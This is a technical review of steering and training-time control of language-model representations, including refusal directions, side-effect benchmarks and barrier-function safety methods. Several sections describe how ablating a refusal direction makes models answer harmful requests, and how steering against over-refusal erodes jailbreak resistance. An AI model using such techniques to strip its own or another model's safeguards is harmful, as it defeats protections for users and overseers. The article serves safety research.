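# Controlling a model's internal representations for safety: during training or afterwards

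## Internal representations and the two times to control them

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to things a person could name, such as the language of the text, whether a statement is true, or whether the model is about to refuse a request. Developers who worry about a model's behaviour can therefore act on these internal patterns directly, as well as changing the model's training examples and instructions.

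Researchers can control a model's internal representations during training or afterwards. Training-time control shapes them while the model is still learning its weights, the numbers that determine its computations. Current models have billions of weights, which stay fixed after training unless someone changes them. Post-hoc control changes an already trained model, either by editing some of its weights or by intervening in its computation as it runs.

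### Activations, layers and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, here simply a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which draws in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update for a vector x as

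x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. What a layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. A developer who adds her own vector does much the same thing as a layer.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input. A representation is the way activations encode a concept or a fact. Many concepts seem to be encoded as a direction, a vector in the space of activations, and the more strongly the concept is present, the further along that direction the activation lies. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and it has exceptions. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) mentions the days of the week, which models arrange in a circle.

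The usual way to find a direction is subtraction. A researcher writes one set of prompts that bring out the concept and another set that do not, records the activation h for each prompt at the same layer and position, and takes the difference of the two averages:

v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

d = v / ‖v‖

The second line divides v by its length, so that d has length one. Whatever the two sets of prompts share, such as grammar or question format, mostly cancels, but any other difference between them remains in the direction. If the prompts with the concept also happen to be longer, d will partly represent prompt length, and you can't tell this from the calculation alone.

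Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so its weights define a direction too, though not necessarily the same one.

### Training, and the measures of its results

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models whose 32-billion-parameter version was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. That model was then trained in 100-billion-token runs weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. The stages that turned the model into an assistant took about nine more days.

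The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as further next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and responses. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the scorer was a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences between answers. Later recipes often replace the reward model with a fixed rule that checks the answer, or use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate scorer.

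Because of the split between 47 days and nine, a developer who shapes representations from the start of pretraining has to pick the concepts before spending most of the budget, while one who works on the finished model can try again the next day.

Fine-tuning does not have to update every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each, the product of two thin matrices. With the rank of 8 used in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the addition to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

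Four measures recur in the experiments. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, in this case 4, as if the model were choosing evenly among four tokens. Small differences in loss are larger than they look, since going from 2.00 to 2.05 nats raises perplexity by about 5 percent.

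AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a probe or other classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, 1 is perfect, and a value well below 0.5 means the classifier ranks the examples backwards. MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is an exam in 57 subjects. It has about 14,000 four-option questions, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), so guessing scores 25 percent. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scores 86.4. Experimenters mostly use MMLU to check whether an intervention has damaged a model. A lower score shows that it has, but a steady score is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because many problems that arise in conversation wouldn't show up on a multiple-choice exam.

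### The basic operations in numbers

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and activations averaged (5, 3) on prompts with some concept and (2, −1) on prompts without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is d = (0.6, 0.8). For a new activation h = (2, 1), the dot product is d·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is how far h extends along the concept's direction.

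Addition pushes the activation along the direction by a chosen strength a:

h + a·d

With a = 2, the result is (3.2, 2.6), and the component along d rises from 2 to 4. A negative a lowers that component.

Projection removes the component altogether:

h − (d·h)d

This gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along d is zero. Addition and projection are both forms of steering when they act on a running model. Projection doesn't change an activation that has no component along d, such as (4, −3), but addition still moves it by the full amount.

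A training objective works by other means. The developer adds to the main task loss an auxiliary loss, a term that rewards or penalises some feature of the activations:

total loss = task loss + λ × representation loss

Let the representation loss be the square of the component along d, so that training discourages the concept. For h = (2, 1), that loss is 4. With a task loss of 2.0 nats and a coefficient λ of 0.1, the total loss is 2.4. If training halves the component, the penalty term drops from 0.4 to 0.1, and the total loss falls as long as the task loss rises by less than 0.3. The coefficient λ therefore sets how much additional task loss is acceptable for a given reduction in the representation loss. Steering edits h directly, whereas training changes the network's weights, all at the same time, so that it produces different activations. The objective covers only what the developer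 specified, so this penalty would be just as low if the network encoded the same concept along another direction.

### Timing is one thing, weights another

These methods differ in when they intervene, during training or afterwards, and in whether they change the weights or only the activations. All four combinations exist, so sorting the methods into "training" and "steering", as people often do, blurs the two distinctions.

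| | Acts on activations | Changes weights |
|---|---|---|
| While the model is learning | Preventative steering: adding an unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards | An auxiliary loss on activations, or a layer of named concepts through which the prediction must pass |
| After it has learned | Steering while the model runs | Building a projection into the weights; unlearning with a representation loss |

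The bottom right corner causes most of the confusion. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) describes a method that freezes a finished model, attaches low-rank adapters, and trains them until the activations match a target, which is the original activations plus a steering vector. This looks like training-time control because it uses a loss and gradient descent, but the method can only rework concepts the model has already formed. The same is true of most unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Preventative steering is the odd case in the other direction. The developer directly changes only activations, but the aim is to keep the weights from learning a trait, which they don't need to learn because the added vector already supplies it.

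"Finished" is relative, since a model that has finished pretraining may be only halfway through its training as an assistant. The distinction depends on whether the network is still learning the thing that the developer wants to control. If it is, later layers can learn to use the control or to work around it. A control added afterwards acts on a network that has already learned that thing without it.

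Whether the weights change also matters in practice, because steering that acts only on activations is part of the software that runs the model, and anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run them without it. Zhang and colleagues judge methods that update weights to be stronger and more persistent. They judge steering at run time to be reversible and to need little compute, but to be more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. This judgement is about mechanism and does not settle whether early or late control works better.

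### From concept bottlenecks to a refusal direction

The older of the modern landmark papers, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), is about control during training. Koh and colleagues trained a network to grade arthritis in knee x-rays by first predicting ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs, and then computing the grade from only those ten numbers. A radiologist who disagrees about the bone spur can change that number and see the grade change. The constraint had little effect on error. The bottleneck model's error was slightly lower than an ordinary network's on the x-rays (0.418 against 0.441) and somewhat higher on a task of naming 200 bird species (19.9 percent against 17.5). Reading concepts out of the ordinary bird network after training was less accurate than building them in, which matters more for the choice between early and late control. Linear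 probes on that network got 9.3 percent of the bird attributes wrong, while the bottleneck models got about 3 percent wrong.

Labeling a neuron with a concept does not ensure that the neuron represents that concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) traced the concept predictions back to the input images and concluded that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. A unit labeled "wing color" may respond to something other than the wing. This objection applies equally to the language models that developers now build around named concepts.

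The post-hoc approach got its name from *Representation Engineering*, in which Zou and colleagues divided the work into reading representations and controlling them. They read a truthfulness direction and acted on it, which raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the models' unaided answers. They also cautioned that a direction good for reading may be poor for control.

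*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) made single directions widely known by suggesting that the refusal behavior models learn in safety training depends on one vector. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing one direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

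Later work has complicated this. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reported cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction tested controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet the rise in refusals, both justified and unjustified, was nearly the same whichever direction was added. Removing directions had less uniform effects. With the safety direction removed, models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the time in the categories unrelated to safety. So a single vector can control a behaviour even if the model also encodes that behaviour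 elsewhere.

### What to ask of a control, and what it entitles anyone to claim

Any control, whether applied during training or afterwards, must be judged on four questions. The first is whether its effect lasts on new prompts, through long outputs, and after the developer stops applying it. The second is what else it changes. The third is whether later fine-tuning undoes it. Durability, the part of the effect that remains after further training, matters because companies and users routinely fine-tune models they did not build. The fourth is what the developer can claim about the model's behaviour as a result of the control, in terms that an outsider could test and find false.

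That last question needs the most care, because the same probe or steering vector can be used to support several different claims. The weakest is that a concept is readable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) warned early on that a probe's accuracy gives no evidence about whether the model uses the concept.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows how wide the gap can be between what probes can read from a model's representations and what the model answers. Laubrock gave six open base models and their post-trained versions German texts and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. He scored probes and answers by d′, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, where zero is chance. On newspaper articles, the median probe scored 2.66, while the models' own answers were mostly near zero. One post-trained model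 scored −1.01, meaning it was more likely to answer "AI" when a person had written the article. The probes did not reveal anything special to the models, since a classifier that only counted words did better on short chat messages (1.73) than the median probe (1.35). On another task, judging the truth of negated statements, probes were at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models answered badly until post-training corrected their answers. A concept can therefore be equally readable before and after fine-tuning but govern the answer in only one of the two cases.

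Showing that a model uses information in its representations requires intervening on them. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a test in which the experimenter checks that the information is present, removes it, checks that performance falls by more than it does after removing an equal amount of random information, then restores the original information to see whether performance recovers. Removal tests whether the model needs the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that activation patching, which transplants the relevant part of an activation from one input to another, tests whether that part is enough to produce the behaviour. Sometimes the network's architecture already shows that a representation isn't used. Koh and colleagues point out that if a network predicts a concept on one branch, to satisfy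 an auxiliary loss, and its answer on another, editing the predicted concept cannot change the answer, however accurate the prediction is.

It is much harder to show that a concept is absent. If one probe fails to find it, another might still succeed, and projecting out one direction leaves whatever the network encodes along others, as the leftover refusals showed. Each serious but failed attempt to recover the concept strengthens the case that it is absent. Such attempts include teaching the concept back to the model and checking whether it learns suspiciously fast.

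The remaining kind of claim is that a model's behaviour stays within a bound, and it need not mention concepts. A developer might state that a steered model refuses at least 95 percent of a published list of harmful requests and loses no more than one point on MMLU. Anyone with access to the steered model can check the claim by running both tests. But the claim covers only that list and that exam. Extending it to untried inputs takes either a mathematical argument, whose assumptions somebody must also check, or a good deal of trust.

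## Steering a finished model: what else changes

Steering a finished model takes little compute and is reversible, but its precision is hard to establish, because a direction that governs refusal may also affect whether the model flatters its users or how it judges a moral dilemma. For a long time, few researchers checked for such side effects. Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* reviewed twelve earlier papers on steering methods and benchmarks. Eight confirmed that the steered model still wrote fluently or passed general exams. Only two tested behaviours closely related to the target, and none checked whether those behaviours held up when users tried to get round them.

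### How SteeringSafety measures side effects

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three open chat models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, towards one goal at a time. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets covering refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and "social behaviours" such as sycophancy (agreeing with users uncritically) and trying to prolong a conversation. All three models date from 2024 and have at most about 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for current frontier models.

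The main experiments had five goals. One was to remove refusal, so that the model answers harmful requests. The others were to reduce two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a text supplied in the prompt and inventing facts), stereotyping in multiple-choice questions, and agreement with toxic statements about demographic groups. Removing refusal is an attack, but Siu and colleagues included it because researchers use these methods mostly for that purpose, and because it shows how easily someone who holds the weights can remove a safeguard. They left out increasing refusal, which tends to make a model refuse everything.

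They compared five methods, which differ both in how they find a direction and in how they apply it.

| Method | Source of the direction | How it acts on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| DIM (difference in means) | Difference between two averages | Projection, at every layer and token |
| ACE (affine concept editing) | Difference between two averages | Projection to a baseline level, at one layer and every token |
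| CAA (contrastive activation addition) | The same difference, from two-option questions | Addition, at one layer, to tokens after the user's instruction |
| PCA (principal component analysis) | The line along which activations vary most | Addition, at one layer and every token |
| LAT (linear artificial tomography) | The line along which differences between random pairs of activations vary most | Addition, at several layers and every token |

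DIM and ACE give different results in the earlier example, where d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). DIM reduces the component of h along d from 2 to zero. But the average activation without the concept, (2, −1), has a component of 0.4 along d, so zero is slightly abnormal. ACE sets the component to 0.4, which changes h to (1.04, −0.28).

For each method, Siu and colleagues searched for the layer and strength that worked best on a validation set. They discarded any setting that shifted the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by an average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of more than 0.1. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

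Two formulas summarise the results, with scores running from 0 to 1:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score), over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²), over the datasets of another kind of behaviour

If steering raises a score from 0.80 to 0.85, it closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 1, so its effectiveness is 25 percent. If it changes three unrelated scores by −10, +2 and 0 points, the entanglement is √(104/3), or about 5.9 points. Squaring gives large changes extra weight. It also discards the sign, so accidental improvements count as entanglement too.

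### The intended effects and the others

Removing refusal worked far better than anything else. Before steering, the models answered fewer than 5 percent of the harmful requests. On the validation prompts, DIM raised this to 79.5 percent for Llama and 77.7 percent for Qwen, while CAA, PCA and LAT stayed below 7 percent on both. No DIM setting for Gemma passed the KL filter.

Steering worked less well for the protective goals. Steering against inventing facts had almost no effect on Gemma or Qwen, although CAA and PCA improved Llama's accuracy by roughly half over its baseline. How well steering kept models from contradicting a supplied text depended on the model and the method. Steering against bias never closed more than 20 percent of the gap, perhaps because the models already scored well.

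The table gives the average side effects in percentage points of entanglement. The figure in brackets is the share that came from changes for the worse. It leaves out political views, which have no agreed better direction.

| Behaviour that changed | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
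| Honesty and misconceptions | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | target | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | target |
| Refusal | target | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Steering barely changed the model's reasoning, whatever the goal, and changed social behaviours and moral judgement most. Older studies usually relied on reasoning and knowledge exams to show that steering had done no damage, so they may have missed these changes.

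Some effects were much larger than the averages. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76 percent, and removing refusal lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26 percent. The averages for refusal include three methods that hardly removed any refusal, so they probably understate the side effects of the two that did.

The largest average side effects in the table come from an attack, so the 76 percent should not be taken as the side effect of using steering for safety. When the goal was protective, entanglement was smaller, ranging from 0.7 to 6.9 points, but so were the benefits. For each point of side effect on Llama, ACE reduced refusal by about 7.9 points, whereas the best method for hallucination produced 1.8 points of improvement.

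Just over half of the side effects were harmful (515 of 990), while 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were also larger, making up 84.3 percent of the sum of the squared changes. The exception was the effect of refusal removal on honesty and misconceptions, where improvements outweighed losses.

Developers often couldn't predict the side effects of steering from the behaviour they were trying to change. Steering against contradictions of the supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, and across all hallucination steering the shifts ranged from 28 percent leftward to 25 percent rightward. When used to steer Llama against invented facts, PCA reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while CAA increased them. In a further experiment, Siu and colleagues steered towards better moral judgement and improved Llama's score by up to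 21.2 percent, but with ACE and CAA the model also became more biased on both measures and invented more facts.

The social behaviour scores are among the rougher measurements. GPT-4o scored each behaviour on about 110 prompts, and its agreement with human annotators averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Siu and colleagues advise reading these scores as trends.

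### Fixing over-refusal weakened resistance to jailbreaks

SteeringSafety shows that side effects are widespread, but it doesn't settle whether a careful developer with a benign aim could avoid the dangerous ones. Goyal and Daumé tested a case with such an aim, reducing over-refusal. Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, and steering looks like a natural remedy.

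Goyal and Daumé used 256 training examples and four open chat models. For four of their five methods, the training examples included proper refusals of harmful requests, so that the vector would reduce only mistaken refusals. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computes one direction for mistaken refusal and another for justified refusal, then removes from the first whatever it shares with the second. They chose the steering strength that gave the largest difference between how often the models answered harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones.

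The table shows the original score out of 100, followed by the range of changes across the five methods. Safety is 100 minus the harmfulness score that a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, assigned. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plainly harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
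| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 97 (−10 to +1) | 55 (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 88 (−3 to +5) | 60 (−18 to −5) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 (+16 to +32) | 95 (−8 to +1) | 92 (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 (+9 to +18) | 92 (+4) | 60 (−16 to −10) |

The steered models answered more harmless requests and, with a few exceptions, still refused plainly harmful ones. They also mostly kept their general ability. The only statistically significant loss on MMLU was 29 points, for one method on Qwen. Falls of 7 or 8 points on the Llama models were not significant, but 500 questions is a fairly small sample for ruling out losses of that size. Resistance to jailbreaks fell for every combination of model and method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method that most increased answers to harmless requests (by 10 points) also reduced safety under jailbreaks the most (by 30 points).

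A developer who ran only the ordinary tests would have approved several of these models. To see why, suppose that a model refuses a request whenever its activation's component along some direction is above zero. Plain harmful requests average 5, and the same requests inside a jailbreak average 1. A steering vector that lowers this component by 2 for every request brings the plain requests down to 3, and the model still refuses them. The jailbreak requests fall to −1, and the model answers them. A test on plain requests shows no change, even though steering has reduced their average margin above the refusal threshold from 5 to 3.

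The activations fit this account. Goyal and Daumé plotted them along their two main directions of variation and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than harmful requests without one did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region also makes it more willing to answer the jailbroken ones. Including refusals of harmful requests among the examples made little difference, presumably because those requests had no jailbreaks either. A developer could add jailbreaks to the examples, but Goyal and Daumé doubt that the protection would extend to new ones.

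### Why steering spills over

The simplest explanation for side effects is that directions overlap. If d and e are unit directions for two concepts, adding a·d to an activation changes its component along e by a × (d·e). With a cosine similarity of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues found between refusal directions, adding one direction with strength 2 moves the activation by 1 along the other. The component along e stays the same only if d and e are at right angles, and a model that encodes more concepts than it has dimensions can't keep all their directions at right angles. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Siu and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis for their results but say their experiments don't establish it.

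Overlap can't be the whole explanation. Partial orthogonalisation puts the steering vector at a right angle to the direction for justified refusal, but it still lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety under jailbreaks by 25 points. That direction is computed from ordinary harmful requests, so being at a right angle to it gives little assurance about requests that the network represents differently. Later layers also transform the steered activation non-linearly, so two directions that are separate at one layer may affect the same behaviour further on.

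Steering strength also causes problems. A fixed vector pushes every token equally, even when the activation already lies where the developer wants it. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the range of workable strengths can be narrow. In a free-text test of steering refusal on Llama-3.2-1B, CAA corrected 73 percent of the answers it was supposed to change at a strength of 1, but only 5 percent at a strength of 1.5, where the text also became less plausible.

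Steering too strongly pushes activations outside the range the network normally produces, and later layers were not trained on such values. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous, and had GPT-4.1-mini score each answer for the trait and for coherence. As the steering strength rose, coherence collapsed, sooner and more steeply when they pushed the model towards an extreme persona than when they pushed it back towards neutral. This is mildly good news for safety, since developers usually want to suppress a trait.

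MMLU scores fell by no more than half a percent for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the text was already incoherent. Other experiments with persona vectors (directions for character traits) have found losses on MMLU, however. Perplexity showed no clear relation to coherence, and scores on an instruction-following test fell only after coherence had. A model can still pick the right multiple-choice answer when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph, which is a problem for much earlier work.

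### Remedies, and what each one preserved

The simplest remedy is to steer less often. Conditional steering compares the prompt's activation with a reference vector and intervenes only if the two are similar enough. Siu and colleagues tried this in place of the KL filter. Dropping the filter alone made steering stronger but often more than doubled the entanglement. With the condition added, refusal removal stayed as strong as in the unfiltered version, and its side effects returned to near the filtered level. Conditional steering usually gave the best results on hallucination too. It failed on bias, because questions about bias were too similar to the ordinary instructions used for calibration and the condition fired at the wrong times. Even on hallucination there were bad cases, such as conditional steering against contradictions, which left Llama partly jailbroken, considerably more biased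 and worse at moral judgement.

Vogels and colleagues adjust the steering strength instead. Their method, in-distribution steering, records activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour and compresses them to fewer dimensions. It then measures how far a new activation lies from that group using the Mahalanobis distance, which is scaled by the group's spread, so a small step in a direction where the group hardly varies counts as a large one. The method sets a limit at the distance that contains 95 percent of the group. For each token, it solves a quadratic equation to find the greatest strength that keeps the activation within the limit. If no strength does, it uses the one that brings the activation closest to the limit. It steers only at layers where the direction separates the two kinds of prompt reasonably well.

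As a one-dimensional example, suppose the desired group's activations average 4 along the direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is two standard deviations from that average. Steering can then move an activation no higher than 6, so one at 1 can move by 5, while one at 5 can move by only 1. A fixed push of 3 would move the second to 8, four standard deviations above the average.

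On six models, in-distribution steering corrected 43 to 64 percent of the answers it was meant to change, averaged over three free-text tasks, compared with 26 to 41 percent for CAA with a strength of 1. The stronger control came with slightly higher perplexity (3.6 to 6.0, against 3.0 to 5.5 for CAA). On refusal, CAA did about as well on most of the models, so the advantage of in-distribution steering came mainly from the other tasks. The evidence that the text stayed coherent is also weaker than it looks, because Vogels and colleagues judged plausibility by perplexity, which Izawa and colleagues found to be a poor guide to coherence.

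Adding a vector to the residual stream disturbs everything that earlier layers have put there, so Izawa and colleagues looked for a better place to intervene. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and its output is the sum of their contributions. To find the heads responsible for a persona, they scored each head by the dot product of its contribution to the persona vector with the vector for the whole attention block. In each model, three heads in one layer stood out for all six personas: heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. Switching off the high-scoring heads in Qwen sharply weakened the persona but left MMLU scores and coherence unchanged. Switching off random heads had no such effect on the persona.

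They then compared how strongly steering at each of five places in the model could express or suppress a trait while keeping coherence at 80 out of 100 or above. Steering the three heads had the strongest effect in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The exceptions on Llama all involved amplifying a harmful trait, so they matter little to a developer who wants to suppress one. Steering the three heads also preserved general ability best when suppressing a trait. It is less certain that these results hold in larger models. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, similar heads existed but were spread over several layers.

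Another option is to train a steering vector for the purpose, but the results have been poor. Goyal and Daumé tested two. One, which they call a supervised steering vector, is trained to make helpful answers more likely. It reduced Qwen's MMLU score from 62 to 33, not far above guessing. The other, ReFT-r1, combines that objective with a probe and a penalty that keeps the intervention sparse. It left MMLU within 4 points of the original on all four models, but safety under jailbreaks, which the training objective didn't include, still fell by 11 to 23 points.

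Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), leaves most activations alone. The axis is a direction that runs from the characters a model can play towards its default persona as a helpful assistant. The developer sets a floor τ, taken from the model's normal range along the axis, and intervenes only when an activation drops below it:

if d·h < τ, replace h with h + (τ − d·h)d

With d = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 1.5, the activation (2, 1) has a component of 2, so capping leaves it unchanged. The activation (1, 0) has a component of 0.6, so capping changes it to (1.54, 0.72), which has a component of 1.5. In the experiments, capping reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that work by giving the model a different persona, with little loss on tests of general ability. Capping does not prevent harmful behaviour that leaves the component along the axis in its normal range.

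Capping, adaptive strength and head-level steering are all designed to keep activations close to normal, and other methods include such limits in the mathematics of the edit. There is decent evidence that these methods protect general ability or text quality, but much less evidence about how they affect other safety behaviours. Vogels and colleagues measured the target behaviour and perplexity. Izawa and colleagues also measured coherence and ran three general tests. Neither group checked whether reducing one fault shifts the model's politics or makes it easier to jailbreak.

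### Some behaviours are hard to steer at all

Besides causing side effects, steering can fail to produce the intended effect for some behaviours. Vogels and colleagues steered six models on seven multiple-choice tasks. In-distribution steering corrected 96 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers on a test of short-sighted choices about rewards, but only 39 percent of Qwen-2.5-7B's. On questions about coordinating with other AI systems, the figures were 12 and 4 percent, respectively. Steering Qwen-2.5-7B to answer MMLU questions correctly cut its number of right answers by about half.

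A single direction seems to suit refusal because refusing is a fairly sharp choice and prompts on either side of it are easy to collect. Being right about both chemistry and history isn't a single choice, so there's no obvious reason for a network to store it as one direction. Siu and colleagues suggest something similar for hallucination, though they stress that they can't distinguish this explanation from others with their data. Within the Qwen family, at least, model size didn't change the pattern much. Social behaviours were the most sensitive to removing refusal at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

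Almost all of these results also come from short answers. Siu and colleagues generated a single token for multiple-choice questions and at most 64 tokens for everything else. They tested inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and accuracy changed by no more than 6.1 points, but the answer was still one choice from a list. Free writing is a harder test because steering acts on every new token, and the model generates later tokens from the steered ones.

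Vogels and colleagues used MERA, an earlier adaptive method, for comparison. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, MERA was the best method for Llama-3.1-8B and corrected half of the answers it was meant to change. But when the same model had to write out its answers, MERA removed all the desired behaviour the model had shown before steering, and perplexity rose to 27.5, compared with 5.4 for in-distribution steering.

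## Mathematical guarantees for steering and erasing concepts

Developers have so far judged steering by experiment, but some methods also come with a theorem about the activations they produce, for instance that no linear classifier can detect a concept in them. An outsider can check such a statement exactly, which nobody can do for "this model is safe". It is harder to establish whether the theorem implies anything about the text the model writes.

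### A safe region and a rule for staying in it

Engineers use control barrier functions to keep robots within a set of safe positions. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its method, BarrierSteer, requires a function g that scores an activation h. The safe region is the set of activations where g(h) ≥ 0.

The function g has to be a learned classifier because nobody can write down where harm begins in a space with thousands of dimensions, as an engineer can write down where a wall is for a robot. Tran and colleagues took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test of resistance to jailbreaks, and put them to each model using nine kinds of attack. A separate model labelled each response safe or unsafe, and the researchers gave every token's activation at layer 20 the label of the whole response, which produced about 2.75 million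 examples per model. The labels are crude, since an unsafe answer may open with a harmless sentence whose tokens also count as unsafe. By default, BarrierSteer trains four small neural networks together. A safe activation should score at least zero on all four, and an unsafe one should score below zero on at least one.

Suppose that h moves with velocity u. The barrier rule is

∇g(h)·u ≥ −α g(h)

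The gradient ∇g(h) points in the direction of g's fastest increase, so the left side is the rate at which the score changes. Inside the region, the score may fall as the activation moves towards the boundary, but the maximum rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary. Outside the region, the right side is positive, so the score has to rise. The function g is a control barrier function if, for every h, there is a velocity that satisfies the rule. In continuous time, a path that starts in the region and always satisfies the rule stays in the region.

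Text arrives one token at a time, so Tran and colleagues treat the difference between successive activations, u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, as the velocity. When the current activation has a negative score, BarrierSteer finds the velocity closest to u₀ that obeys the rule and replaces hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u. With a single barrier, this needs no search:

u = u₀ + max(0, −α g(hₜ) − ∇g(hₜ)·u₀) ∇g(hₜ) / |∇g(hₜ)|²

In the linear case, g(h) = w·h + b, the gradient is w everywhere, and the smallest correction that restores g = 0 is −g(h)w/|w|². For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (0, 0), then g(h) = −5 and |w|² = 25, so the correction is (0.6, 0.8). Adding it to h gives g = 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

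BarrierSteer makes exactly this correction if α = 1 and the activation was not already moving. The main experiments used much smaller values of α. With α = 0.1, the correction is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the score only from −5 to −4.5. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one step may not bring an activation into the safe region. A small α can still stop a sudden crossing, because the formula cancels the whole movement towards the boundary. If the previous activation scored 2 and the current one scores −1, the same linear formula gives a new activation with a score of 2.1.

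### Merging several barriers

To enforce several barriers at once, BarrierSteer merges them into one:

G(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κ gₖ(h))

G never exceeds the lowest individual score, so every barrier is satisfied whenever G ≥ 0. For scores of 1 and 2, G is 0.69 with κ = 1 and almost exactly 1 with κ = 100. Tran and colleagues proved that the correction obeys the barrier rule for G if the barriers are smooth and the difference between two tokens is a good approximation of the local movement.

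One test on Qwen2-1.5B merged 14 barriers, each trained separately for one category of harm. The unsteered model gave harmful answers to 22.8 percent of the test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7 percent on average, and the merged barrier reduced it to 0.86 percent.

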